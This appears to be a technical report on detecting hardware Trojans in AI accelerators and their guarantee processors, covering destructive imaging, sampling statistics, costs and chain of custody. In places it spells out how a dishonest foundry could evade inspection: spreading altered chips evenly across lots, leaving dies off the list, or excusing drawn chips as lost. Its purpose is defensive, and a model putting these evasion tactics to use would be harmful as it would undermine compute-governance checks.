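The remedy has little effect on the chip's size, timing or power use if the designer applies it early enough. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. The resulting processor was 0.013% larger, with penalties of 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but the comparison would expose it because the approved design would no longer contain anything that resembled it.

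Someone has to check each cell library once to list the banned cells. Foundries often supply these libraries, so an inspector who distrusts the foundry would do better to work from images of real chips than from the foundry's documents. Banning these cells won't help accelerators already in production unless the designer revises the layout.

### Why more samples do not cure a blind spot

The reanalysis contains examples of both independent and correlated misses. At 65 nanometres, the new method confused one similar pair about half the time, largely because of flaws in the images. If such flaws fall in different places on different chips, an inspector who examines three tampered chips will miss the change in all of them about one time in eight. With an identical pair, the inspector will miss the change in every chip for the same reason, so q is zero for that kind of change and examining more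 chips doesn't help.

The Bochum experiments also left some kinds of tampering untested. Dorschel and colleagues considered only an attacker who swaps one cell from the library for another, which somebody with brief access to the design files could do. They acknowledge that a fully malicious foundry has more freedom. It could alter the doping, the traces of other elements that set how a transistor behaves, and earlier research has shown that such changes need not be obvious in an image. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker under no restrictions. This is a problem for the sampling proposal, which is meant to deter the foundry itself.

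Inspectors can respond by using several methods with different weaknesses and keeping some of them secret. For verification in general, Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential. A foundry that doesn't know which images the laboratory takes can't be sure that the laboratory will miss a given change. Petrie and Aarne mention the option of running a guarantee processor's logic on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The array's regular structure might be easier to check, and because the same logic can be configured in many ways, a foundry would have trouble knowing in advance which part of the chip to corrupt.

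A programme could also keep measuring how reliably it detects discrepancies. Altering a copy of a design file takes almost no effort, so a supervisor could plant a few discrepancies in the copy used for each sampled chip and count how many the analysts report. This would reveal tired analysts and bad images, but it would not measure how well the programme detects kinds of tampering that nobody has thought to plant.

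### From 28 nanometres to a current accelerator

Foundries make today's leading accelerators on processes marketed as 4 or 3 nanometres. These names no longer refer to any one dimension, but the narrowest wires are only about 15 nanometres wide. An Nvidia Blackwell accelerator has more than 200 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, while the 28-nanometre test chip covered less than one square millimetre.

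Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as features shrink. Their evidence is thin, because the average similarity score hardly differs between 90, 65 and 40 nanometres (0.35 to 0.37), and only the single 28-nanometre library scores clearly higher, at 0.5. They are also optimistic that their method would work on finer processes, as long as vias remain visible and distinctive. The sensitivity of such an examination on a current accelerator is therefore unknown, and planners have no measurement to support assuming 100%.

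Engineers in a US research project called RAVEN have got as far as analysing 10-nanometre chips. They used an argon ion beam to strip the layers and a multi-beam microscope to photograph them. The beam removed some areas cleanly but left remnants of the layer above in others. The work covered how to obtain complete images, which an inspector needs first, but not how many hidden changes someone could find in them. Chipmakers are also beginning to run power wiring across the back of the chip. Inspectors who photograph the cells from that side, as the blue team did, would have to remove this wiring first.

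### What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose the laboratory photographs every layer and every shape agrees with the reference design. The chip could still betray its owner in several ways.

- **Copied keys.** A security chip proves its identity with a secret key. If the factory installs the key and keeps a copy, the chip is physically identical to an honest one. Baker and colleagues call for secure key generation and for a way to revoke keys, so that a stolen one doesn't remain useful forever.
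- **A flaw in the approved design.** Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that mutually distrustful parties make each other justify every design choice.
- **Malicious firmware.** Under secure boot, the first piece of firmware vouches for itself, so a corrupted version might hide its own corruption. Baker and colleagues suggest delayering and scanning the memory that holds this code. That works for code fixed in the chip's structure, but code stored as electric charge doesn't appear in an ordinary comparison of layouts.
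- **A layout that doesn't implement the readable design.** Reviewers study a description of the logic, whereas the microscope shows shapes. To connect the two, inspectors can reconstruct the circuit from the images or rerun the software that produced the layout. Baker and colleagues warn that rerunning it may give a different result each time, and cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one modern design.

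The examination also has to cover everything in the package that could interfere with the governance circuitry, because a perfect match for the main processor does not rule out tampering in a component beside it.

### When an honest chip looks guilty

The better of the two methods made 91 false reports on a chip with 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000. An analyst who needed ten seconds to dismiss each one would spend 172 hours on that chip. To keep the risk of wrongly judging an untampered chip to be tampered with down to 0.1%, the analyst could mistakenly confirm only about one in 62 million of these reports.

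Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate per chip is too high for a large programme. If inspectors examine 1,000 chips a year from an honest foundry, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, so the foundry would face an accusation in most years.

Such an alarm would also be very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose inspectors believe there is a 1% chance that somebody tampered with 1,000 of a million chips. They sample 1,000 and recognise every tampered chip they draw. They will get at least one alarm 86% of the time if there was tampering and 63% of the time if there wasn't. An alarm should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of tampering from 1% to about 1.4%.

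Examining each flagged chip a second time reduces the risk of a false accusation. If the second examination confirms only one in a hundred false alarms and every true alarm, that risk falls from 63% to 1%. A confirmed finding then has a 39% chance of being real tampering, which is enough to justify taking more chips from the same production lot but probably not enough to punish anyone. If another independent check of the same quality also confirmed the finding, the chance of tampering would rise to about 98%.

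To check a suspicious spot, inspectors can clean the chip and photograph it again, if they haven't yet removed the layer, and then look at the same spot on other chips. Dust rarely settles on the same cell twice, whereas a change in a mask appears on every chip printed from it. This repetition makes a real discovery easier to confirm, although it also means that inspectors who miss the change on one chip are more likely to miss it on others. Accidental mask defects repeat too, so somebody still has to work out what the altered circuit does before calling it sabotage. If only one chip in the lot differs, perhaps because someone swapped a component during packaging, inspectors have no second copy to check. Proving a finding to outsiders who distrust the laboratory is even harder, and depends on how inspectors guarded the chip.

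### Microscope time and destroyed chips

The blue team's microscope took 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres. At that speed, one layer of a Blackwell accelerator would take almost seven years. The MultiSEM 706, from the German optics company ZEISS, is much faster. It scans with 91 electron beams at once and records more than three terabytes an hour. If each pixel were five nanometres wide, about three would fit across the narrowest wire. At one byte per pixel, a single layer would produce 64 terabytes of data and take 21 hours to scan. A hundred layers would take 89 days, not counting the time needed to remove each layer or retake bad images.

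Baker and colleagues propose three ways to shorten this, all at added expense:

- **Across layers.** For a chip with N layers, the laboratory takes N copies, strips each one down to a different layer and scans them all at the same time.
- **Across chips.** It scans the same layer of several sampled chips at once, which it may need to do anyway to average out noise.
- **Within a layer.** It uses many electron beams, or perhaps cuts each chip into slices perpendicular to its surface. Baker and colleagues point out that some machines for making masks already have 260,000 beams.

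Examining different layers on different chips has a drawback that the proposal doesn't discuss. If inspectors see only one layer in a hundred on each sampled chip, they will find a change confined to one layer in only one in a hundred of the tampered chips they draw. That doesn't matter if the foundry altered every chip. But if it altered 1,000 chips in a million and inspectors sample 1,000, the probability of detection drops from 63% to 1%. To get back to 63%, inspectors would have to examine every layer of each sampled chip or destroy a hundred times as many chips.

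The other large expense is the chips themselves. Nvidia ships millions of accelerators a year, at tens of thousands of dollars each. The estimates below assume five million a year at $40,000 each, which are round numbers, not published figures. They also assume a separate guarantee processor that costs $20. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell's computing power, enough to double-check one of the Blackwell's 192 main processing units. That would take up roughly eight square millimetres of silicon on the same manufacturing process.

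| | Whole accelerator | Guarantee processor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon to photograph | 1,600 mm² | 8 mm² |
| Chips destroyed each year at 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $100,000 |
| Chips destroyed each year at 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $1 million |
| Scanning time for one layer | 21 hours | 7 minutes |
| Scanning time for 100 layers | 89 days | 11 hours |
| Microscopes needed to scan 100 layers of 5,000 chips a year | about 1,200 | about 6 |

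Destroying one in a thousand accelerators costs the maker at most 0.1% of its sales, whatever their price, and less if it can easily build replacements. Petrie and Aarne guess that, for the entire guarantee system, AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support. Destroying one accelerator in a hundred would use up at least half of the 1–2% budget. The microscopes are a bigger obstacle. Multi-beam machines cost millions of dollars each, so 1,200 of them would cost well over a billion dollars, excluding staff.

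Inspectors could save microscope time by scanning only the accelerator's security block, if they could rule out that the block was a decoy, but they would still lose a $40,000 accelerator with each inspection. With a separate guarantee processor, they could take samples before anyone attaches it to an accelerator, and could afford to take many more. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the guarantee processor controls what enters and leaves the accelerator, verification doesn't require trust in the accelerator's internal operation. The accelerator would then need much less inspection. Because a guarantee processor affects speed less than the accelerator does, its designers might also be able to choose an older, coarser process on which inspectors have already measured how well their methods work.

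Petrie and Aarne note that a guarantee processor on a separate chip is easier to bypass or leave out than one built into the main chip. A separate chip also needs protection between sampling and assembly, so inspectors would still want to open a few finished devices.

Methods that leave the chip intact would avoid most of these costs, but none is close to ready. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory X-ray instrument that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. The previous detector took about 240 hours, and two might have been enough for comparable quality. At the two-hour pace, the same instrument would need about 3,000 years to image a Blackwell accelerator, assuming its circuitry is ten micrometres thick, and it would not resolve the finest features. Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that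 produce intense X-rays, are faster and produce sharper images, but they are impractical for routine work.

Inspectors could also photograph wafers inside the factory, before the next layer covers the one they want to see. In Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes*, Michael Yu of PDF Solutions says a leading factory can hold a wafer for only a little under two hours between steps. Scanning a whole wafer with one electron beam can take days, so inspectors would see only a small part of each wafer. They would also be working inside the factory they suspect.

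### Holding the chips or releasing them at once

An authority can keep a production lot in a warehouse until the laboratory clears it, or let the maker sell the lot while the examination continues. Holding the lot is the only way to stop a single tampered batch from reaching its buyers. If the lot has already been sold, inspectors have to trace and recall the chips, and buyers' main protection is the threat of late detection and punishment.

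At five million accelerators a year, one week's output is worth $3.8 billion. If the maker pays 10% a year to finance its stock, holding every accelerator for a week costs about $380 million a year, almost twice as much as destroying one chip in a thousand. An 89-day hold would tie up $49 billion of accelerators and cost $4.9 billion a year, or 2.4% of sales. Buyers would also receive each accelerator about three months closer to its successor's release, which few would accept without a very strong reason.

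The authority could shorten the wait by taking samples as soon as the wafers are finished. Packaging takes weeks, and the laboratory could use that time to photograph at least the most important layers. These samples would also cost less because they would not include memory or packaging. However, they would not reveal anything done to the other chips afterwards.

Guarantee processors are much easier to hold until the inspection results arrive. An 89-day stock at $20 each is worth about $24 million, so the maker could build them a few months ahead, keep them under guard until then, and attach them only to accelerators that are ready to ship.

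## Tampering with only some lots or some buyers' chips

If a foundry altered every accelerator, the first one inspected would reveal the tampering, provided the laboratory could recognise the change. A foundry that expects inspections therefore has a reason to alter only as many chips as it needs. It may also want to keep altered chips out of its own country's data centres, or to limit how many outsiders might find the change by accident.

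*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical foundry making a batch of at least 100 chips for smart cards that bank customers use to log in. The foundry uses a separate mask to add a Trojan to a small number of the chips. If five chips in 100 were altered and the bank destroyed three to check them, it would have only a 14% chance of finding an altered one. The paper concludes that destroying a few chips can't show that such a batch is free of Trojans, and that a foundry might attempt such tampering whenever the expected profit exceeds the cost of the extra masks. The foundry wouldn't need to remember which cards it had altered, because the attack could later start automatically in all of them.

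### What a partial change costs

A mask prints the same pattern on every wafer, so a foundry that wants to change only some wafers must either use a second version of at least one mask or process those wafers differently.

A full set of masks costs more than $1 million for a 28-nanometre process, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and up to about $40 million at 3 nanometres, according to an older SemiAnalysis estimate in *the dark side of the semiconductor*. *CATCH* (2025), a model of chip manufacturing costs, treats masks as a fixed cost, so they add most to the cost of each chip in small runs. A $40 million set used for only 1,000 altered chips adds $40,000 to each, about the price assumed earlier for a whole accelerator. The wafers cost much less, about $500,000 for 25 at the price given in the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*.

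The $40 million is an upper limit, since a small change might affect only a few layers and the foundry could reuse the other masks. A state could afford the full price anyway, so the need for accomplices may be a bigger deterrent. Factories record which mask and which machine processed each wafer, so that engineers can trace defects. Accomplices would have to make the extra mask, store it, use it on the chosen wafers and falsify the records, without engineers noticing anything odd when they compare results between lots. Dorschel and colleagues think that attacks on masks or processing often require noticeable departures from normal practice, or more extensive collusion. However, the foundry could plausibly explain the extra mask as a revision, because designers sometimes order revised masks during production to fix a fault.

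A lone insider would find it easier to make the cell swap in the design files that Dorschel and colleagues studied. The factory will copy the swap into the masks without further help, but it will then appear on every chip, so inspectors need to examine only one chip to find it. Sampling is therefore most effective against the attack that takes the fewest people, and large samples are needed mainly against an organised foundry.

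Making a guarantee processor on an older process would make it easier to inspect, but would also make a second set of masks cheaper. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, estimates that a mask set at 28 nanometres costs $2–3 million.

### The same thousand chips in one lot or many

Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that a standard wafer has room for about 115 chips of 520 square millimetres. It has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, the size of each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell accelerator, and some of those 65 will be faulty. The research group Epoch AI likewise estimates that a wafer yields dozens of usable AI chips. If each wafer yields 40, a lot contains 1,000 usable chips.

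Suppose a foundry makes 1,000 such lots, a million chips in all, and tampers with 1,000 chips. Inspectors can afford to examine 1,000, and they recognise every altered chip they examine. They could choose their sample in three ways:

- **Simple random sampling.** They draw 1,000 chips from the whole million, ignoring the lots.
- **Stratified sampling.** They draw one chip at random from every lot.
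- **Cluster sampling.** They pick 100 lots at random and draw ten chips from each. This is tempting because they only have to open a tenth of the crates.

The chance of finding at least one altered chip depends on how the foundry has distributed them:

| Where the 1,000 altered chips are | Simple random | One from every lot | Ten from each of 100 lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one lot | 63% | 100% | 10% |
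| 500 in each of two lots | 63% | 75% | 19% |
| 100 in each of ten lots | 63% | 65% | 49% |
| 40 in each of 25 lots | 63% | 64% | 58% |
| One in every lot | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Simple random sampling has the same chance of detecting tampering however the altered chips are spread across lots or buyers, because the basic formula depends only on the number of altered chips. Cluster sampling does very badly if the foundry has altered one whole lot, since inspectors find nothing unless that lot is among the 100 they picked. If it is, the first chip they inspect reveals the tampering, and the other nine add almost no information.

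Inspecting one chip from every lot is certain to detect tampering if the foundry altered every chip in a lot and the laboratory always recognises the change. If the laboratory had only a 50% chance of recognising it, the chance of detection would fall to 50%, and the chance under simple random sampling would fall to 39%.

### Why the foundry should spread its altered chips evenly

A foundry that knows inspectors will take one chip from every lot can lower its risk by spreading the altered chips out. To see why, take two lots of n chips each, with a altered chips in the first and b in the second. Both lots pass inspection with probability:

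(1 − a/n)(1 − b/n) = 1 − (a + b)/n + ab/n²

The foundry needs a fixed total, so a + b is constant and only the product ab can change. That product is largest when a and b are equal. With 900 altered chips in one lot of 1,000 and 100 in the other, the foundry escapes 9% of the time. With 500 in each, it escapes 25% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any number of lots. Whenever one lot holds at least two more altered chips than another, moving one altered chip from the first lot to the second improves the foundry's chances, so its chances are best when every lot holds the same number.

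In the example, that means one altered chip in each of 1,000 lots. Each lot passes with probability 0.999 and all of them pass with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the chance of detection is 63%. This is the lowest chance of detection when inspectors test one chip per lot, and it matches the chance under simple random sampling. Stratifying the sample therefore requires no extra chips and gives the foundry no arrangement to exploit.

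A foundry that tampers by using a second mask would find it awkward to spread altered chips perfectly evenly across lots, because the natural unit is a whole wafer. It can do nearly as well by altering one wafer of 40 chips in each of 25 lots, which carries a 64% chance of detection, almost the same as altering one chip in every lot. Sampling a chip from every lot mainly forces the foundry to interfere with 25 lots instead of one, hiding the second mask and correcting the records each time. How much that deters the foundry depends on how closely anyone watches the factory.

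### Sampling every wafer

Inspectors can go further and take one chip from every wafer. If the foundry altered every chip on a wafer, they are then certain to sample an altered one. This is infeasible for accelerators. Five million Blackwells a year contain ten million large pieces of silicon, from about 250,000 wafers. At $20,000 a wafer, the sampled pieces would cost only about $125 million if inspectors took them before packaging, but photographing every layer of them would occupy some 30,000 multi-beam microscopes.

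Sampling every wafer would be easy for small guarantee processors. A wafer has room for about 8,600 chips of eight square millimetres. If 8,000 of them work, 625 wafers supply five million accelerators. Taking one processor from each wafer would cost $12,500 a year at $20 apiece, and a single multi-beam microscope could scan all 625 in about ten months. If the foundry had altered one of the wafers, this sample would certainly include a processor from it, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have a 63% chance of including one.

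The small size of these chips also helps the foundry, since one altered wafer would supply 8,000 compromised devices. Sampling each wafer misses any chip that someone swaps in during packaging, when an attacker could target individual chips in any number of lots.

Larger lots need more samples. Suppose a lot contains 5,000 chips and the foundry alters 1,000 of them. An inspector who takes a single chip has only a 20% chance of finding the tampering, and a foundry that knew the rule would choose that lot. Taking five chips raises the chance to 67%. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a quality-control standard that the department later withdrew, recommends sampling each part of a lot in proportion to its size when the lot has recognisable parts.

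### Why military inspectors can open only a few parts

Makers of weapons and spacecraft already destroy a few electronic parts from each production lot to inspect them. In this process, called destructive physical analysis, a laboratory opens the parts and checks their materials, internal wiring and workmanship. Under the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1580, *Destructive Physical Analysis for Electronic, Electromagnetic, and Electromechanical Parts*, the results help determine whether a buyer accepts the lot.

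Samples for destructive physical analysis are small. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard requires 2% of a lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to 30. The standard recommends doubling this for parts that are not on the approved lists, and allows smaller samples of costly or scarce parts. The paper also reports that samples of one to five parts are most common in practice. The European Space Agency's *Destructive Physical Analysis of EEE Components* (2024) sets a default of three randomly selected parts from each manufacturing lot. NASA's *Destructive Physical Analysis Testing Specification for the Space Station Program* (1996) specified three parts or 1% of the lot, up to five, and allowed a sample of two if each part cost more than $1,500.

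These numbers make sense if the parts in a lot resemble each other. When a machine is badly adjusted or a batch of material is contaminated, many or all of the parts usually share the defect, and three or five are enough to show it. The Department of Defense's 1989 sampling standard states this assumption openly. It asks for lots made "under essentially the same conditions", and bases its method on a series of lots from a stable production environment. A tamperer has no reason to provide either. For a lot of 1,000 chips, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip would be:

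| Parts opened | All 1,000 altered | One wafer of 40 altered | One chip altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (European default) | 100% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5 (upper end of common US practice) | 100% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 20 (2% of the lot) | 100% | 56% | 2% |

Other reasonable ways these standards reduce inspection work would also help a dishonest manufacturer. The 1989 standard lets inspectors switch to smaller samples after ten consecutive lots pass, if production is steady and few defects are found, so a foundry could deliver ten honest lots before it started tampering. NASA's 1996 specification let laboratories open parts that had already failed an electrical test when good ones were scarce or expensive. Rejected parts are adequate for checking workmanship, but a foundry that decides which chips to reject can also influence which ones the laboratory opens.

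An accelerator programme can sample every lot, as destructive physical analysis does, but it would need different sample sizes and a different examination. Destructive physical analysis looks for cracks, weak connections and contamination. It does not compare billions of transistors with a layout, so a part containing a Trojan could pass.

### Tampering aimed at one buyer

A foreign state might want to put a hidden switch only in the accelerators bought by one rival government or company. Suppose a foundry makes ten million chips and alters all 10,000 in one buyer's consignment. If inspectors sample 1,000 chips at random from world production, they have a 63% chance of drawing at least one altered chip. If the buyer sends a single chip from its own delivery to a laboratory that can recognise the change, it is certain to find the tampering.

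This is stratified sampling again, with consignments in place of lots. If every buyer took 10,000 chips, there would be 1,000 consignments, and sampling one chip from each would use up 1,000 chips, as many as the worldwide sample. However, the chips must already be assigned to a buyer when they are sampled, so the inspection destroys full-price finished accelerators instead of cheaper silicon from the wafer.

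The foundry can respond by altering only some of the chips in a shipment. If it alters half, a sample of seven has a 99% chance of including at least one altered chip. If it alters only 1%, the buyer needs to sample 294 chips for 95% confidence of finding one in a shipment of this size. A switch that shuts down a data centre has to be in a large share of its AI chips, so a few samples will find it, but a single altered chip will almost certainly go undetected.

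### Comparing chips with each other

Buyers usually have no reference design, but if the foundry has altered one buyer's chips and not another's, the two buyers can each have a chip photographed and compare the images. This would not reveal a change made to both. A difference wouldn't prove sabotage either, because the designer may have ordered a legitimate mask revision between the two chips. The buyers could then demand an explanation from the designer, who knows which revisions it ordered.

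Ashok and colleagues apply the same idea to tests that leave a chip working. They place a diamond sensor on a running chip, map the magnetic fields from its currents, and have software sort the maps into groups without telling it which chips are clean. Each map takes one to five minutes. If inspectors could run such a test cheaply on every chip, a foundry would gain nothing by altering only a few. So far, though, they have tried it only on a reconfigurable chip with its packaging opened, and the smallest trigger they could detect took up 0.5% of the circuit's logic. That share of a Blackwell would be a billion transistors, far more than a Trojan needs.

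Destructive inspection could help improve tests of this kind. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) accept in *Design for Assurance* that nobody can destroy a whole batch to find a few Trojans, but note that the details recovered from a dismantled chip can support more accurate measurements of other chips' power use, timing or radiation. Inspectors could measure each sampled chip before taking it apart, then use the measurements from clean chips as a standard for the rest. But untampered chips also differ slightly from one another, and that variation can hide a small Trojan.

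### Assigning chips to customers at random

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random assortment of devices, so that an attacker cannot buy up a compromised batch. This would also protect an unsuspecting buyer whom a foundry has targeted.

Suppose again that the foundry has altered 10,000 chips out of ten million. If the targeted buyer orders 10,000 chips and they are assigned at random, about ten of them will be altered instead of all 10,000. To get 1,000 altered chips into that buyer's data centres, the foundry would have to alter about a million, or a tenth of world production. A worldwide sample of just 30 chips would then have a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip. Random assignment therefore makes worldwide sampling much more effective against attacks on a single buyer, because the foundry has to alter so many chips that a small sample is likely to catch one.

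Shuffling chips among buyers protects large buyers less well. A company that buys 30% of all accelerators will receive about 3,000 of the 10,000 altered ones however well they are shuffled. Shuffling also does little against a thief who needs only one altered device, since a buyer of 10,000 chips is almost certain to receive at least one. And a customer working with the foundry could test its own chips for the hidden function, keep the altered ones and look for more on the second-hand market, unless a registry tracked who held each device.

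The commercial obstacles are considerable:

- **Different products.** Customers order different models, memory sizes and server designs, and the authority can shuffle chips only among customers who want the same thing. Some cloud companies design their own accelerators, so there may be no other customer to exchange with.
- **Delivery dates.** Large buyers negotiate for early deliveries. To mix the output of many lots, the maker has to collect a stock before it ships anything, and every week of waiting adds to its financing costs.
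- **Shared faults.** Customers may prefer chips from a single lot, because these tend to behave alike and are easier to recall if a fault appears.
- **Control over sales.** The maker would have to let an outsider decide which chips go to whom, and to reveal its customers and their orders in the process.

Shuffling only the guarantee processors would avoid most of these problems. If every accelerator used the same model of guarantee processor, an authority could mix the output of many wafers in one store and draw processors at random as assembly lines needed them. Customers would still get the accelerators they ordered, on roughly the same dates, and a stock of $20 chips is cheap to hold. A foundry could no longer steer altered processors to a chosen buyer, although it might still tamper with the accelerators themselves.

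## Choosing the sample and guarding the chosen chips

The detection probabilities so far assume that inspectors draw from all the chips the foundry made, and that the chips they open are the ones they drew. A foundry that can't hide its changes from a microscope has a strong incentive to keep tampered chips out of the draw or to swap them for clean ones after they are drawn.

Cryptographers have had the same worry about security chips that run programs for strangers. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, sketches a procedure. The seller registers every chip in a batch on a public ledger, a public source of random numbers determines which chips to destroy, the laboratories publish their results, and a second draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. The workshop "did not arrive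 at a protocol". Most of the obstacles come late in the procedure, but the first step, registering the chips, is also harder than it looks.

### Listing every chip

Inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't on the list. If a foundry makes 1,000 tampered chips and leaves them all off, the probability of detection is zero, however many listed chips the inspectors destroy. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector can be certain that a state has declared all its warheads and isn't secretly making more.

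Undeclared production seems to happen even with cheap chips. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls investigating a bad lot of memory cards, all sold as the same product under the same brand. He dissolved the packaging of a number of cards in acid and found that the chips inside varied widely. He suspected "ghost runs", production that never appeared in the official records.

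An AI chip foundry could keep dies off the list without a secret production line by reporting 39 usable dies per wafer instead of 40, a yield that wouldn't look suspicious. Over 250,000 wafers a year, it could leave out 250,000 dies, enough for 125,000 Blackwells.

Inspectors can close this gap by listing wafer positions instead of finished chips. A wafer with room for 65 chips gets 65 entries, and the foundry has to account for each one, including the 25 it calls faulty. Inspectors can then test some of the rejects and watch the foundry destroy the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. To catch whole wafers left off the list, they propose a register of chipmaking machines and random factory visits to look for unregistered production. None of these measures would work against a state that hid an entire factory, which intelligence agencies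 would have to find.

Unlisted chips are most useful to a foundry whose customer is colluding with it. An honest buyer can read a chip's serial number and look it up. To fool that buyer, the foundry would have to give the unlisted chip the same number as a listed one, and inspectors would notice only if they inspected both chips. If they checked a random 1% of the chips in use, they would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both chips in a given pair. With 1,000 such pairs, they would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. A registry that covered every installed chip would expose the duplicates much more reliably.

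### Fixing the list before the draw

The foundry has to commit to its list before anyone knows which chips the inspectors will pick. Otherwise it could delete the entry for a tampered chip, or renumber the list so that the draw selects untampered ones.

Cankaya (2026), in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes a cheap way to make such a commitment, although Cankaya's aim is to stop an insider from erasing evidence of smuggled chips. Factories commonly burn an identification number into tiny fuses on each chip while it is still part of the wafer. The number typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the chip's position. An inspector can read it through four or five test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Cankaya infers that TSMC has an archive of these numbers and wants the company to publish a fingerprint of it.

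The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree. A hash function turns each entry into a short string, and nobody knows how to find a different entry that gives the same string. The foundry joins the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one string, the root, is left. The root changes if anyone alters any entry. Five million entries need 23 rounds of pairing, so the foundry can prove that a chip is on the list by revealing that chip's entry and 23 other strings, without revealing the other entries. Cankaya notes that a public log of website security certificates has used the same structure since 2013 and holds more than 2.5 billion certificates.

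The root proves that nobody has changed the record since its publication, but not that the record was true in the first place, because a foundry can commit to a false list as easily as to a correct one. Cankaya acknowledges this in a footnote but calls the threat "somewhat contrived", since the foundry would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chips that already exist, but a poor one for a sampling programme announced in advance, because the foundry is the suspect and knows what the list is for.

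A committed list also needs a strict rule about missing chips. In the earlier example, 1,000 chips in a million were tampered with, and a sample of 1,000 had a 63% chance of detecting it. If the foundry may excuse one missing chip as lost or broken, it will use the excuse for a tampered one, and the chance falls to 26%. With two excuses it falls to 8%. A drawn chip that the foundry can't hand over should therefore count as a failed inspection. But honest foundries occasionally break chips, so this rule is fair only if the listed chips are in safe storage before the draw.

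### The records chipmakers keep now

Chipmakers already have commercial reasons to trace individual chips and are working on ways to do it. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that both factories and chip designers trace their products, but mostly with custom systems that cover part of the supply chain and don't share data across all of it.

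The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the problem on 27 January 2026. According to NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), a summary of one session, speakers from Google and Microsoft argued that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone. Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a way to detect malicious tampering without destroying the chip, using data collected during manufacturing. At another session, NIST reports, a speaker from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) called tracing the origin of chips a longstanding challenge and said better records for commercial parts would make military systems more trustworthy.

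*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that the participating companies were willing to agree on standards and shared terms, but reluctant to expose proprietary data or give up their own systems. Nobody had settled who should pay. Packages that combine pieces of silicon from several suppliers made the work more urgent, because their buyers have to trust a network of firms. NIST planned to start on a prototype within a couple of months and to hold another workshop in spring 2027.

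One workshop group of carmakers, chip companies and design-software firms asked how to verify data from foreign sources, which matters more for sampling than any of the agreed points. A common format would help inspectors read a foundry's list, and IBM's method might help them check it, but only if they received the factory's measurements before the foundry could edit them.

### A draw that neither side can steer

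Once the list is fixed, the two sides can produce a random number together. Each picks a long secret number and publishes its hash. Then both reveal their numbers, and a published formula turns the sum into a set of positions on the list. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

Whoever reveals last can work out the result before revealing, so a foundry that saw a tampered chip in the sample might claim a computer failure and ask to start again. Allowing one redraw would cut the chance of detection in the earlier example from 63% to 40%, so a refusal to reveal also has to count as a failed inspection. The workshop's alternative is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. The two sides could add the beacon's number to their own, so that neither side supplies the last number or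 has to trust the beacon's operator.

Nobody should be able to predict the draw while the foundry can still choose which chips to alter. If inspectors made the selection and kept it secret, a bribed inspector could leak it. In a joint draw, where several parties each contribute a number, nobody can leak the selection early because it doesn't exist until the last number is revealed.

Inspectors may also want to pick some chips on suspicion. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that laboratories usually reserve their strongest methods for small samples, high-risk lots and parts that have already raised doubts. Under a proposal in the workshop notes, whistleblowers could nominate chips if they put down a deposit. This could be very effective, since an insider may know exactly which wafer to open. But inspectors should check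 chips picked on suspicion in addition to the random sample and leave them out of the probability calculation. An agreement would probably also have to limit these picks, because a rival could use them to try to learn secrets.

### Sealing first, drawing second

If the foundry still holds the chips after the draw, it can replace a tampered chip with a clean one before the inspectors arrive. So it is better to seal every crate as it leaves the production line, draw the sample, and then open only the crates that contain the chosen chips. Holding the entire output for one extra day would add about $55 million a year to the maker's financing costs.

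Sealing starts the chain of custody, the records and physical protection that show the chip examined is the one selected and hasn't been altered. Choosing who supplies the seals is difficult because the foundry won't want unknown devices from a rival state in its plant, and inspectors won't trust seals made by the foundry.

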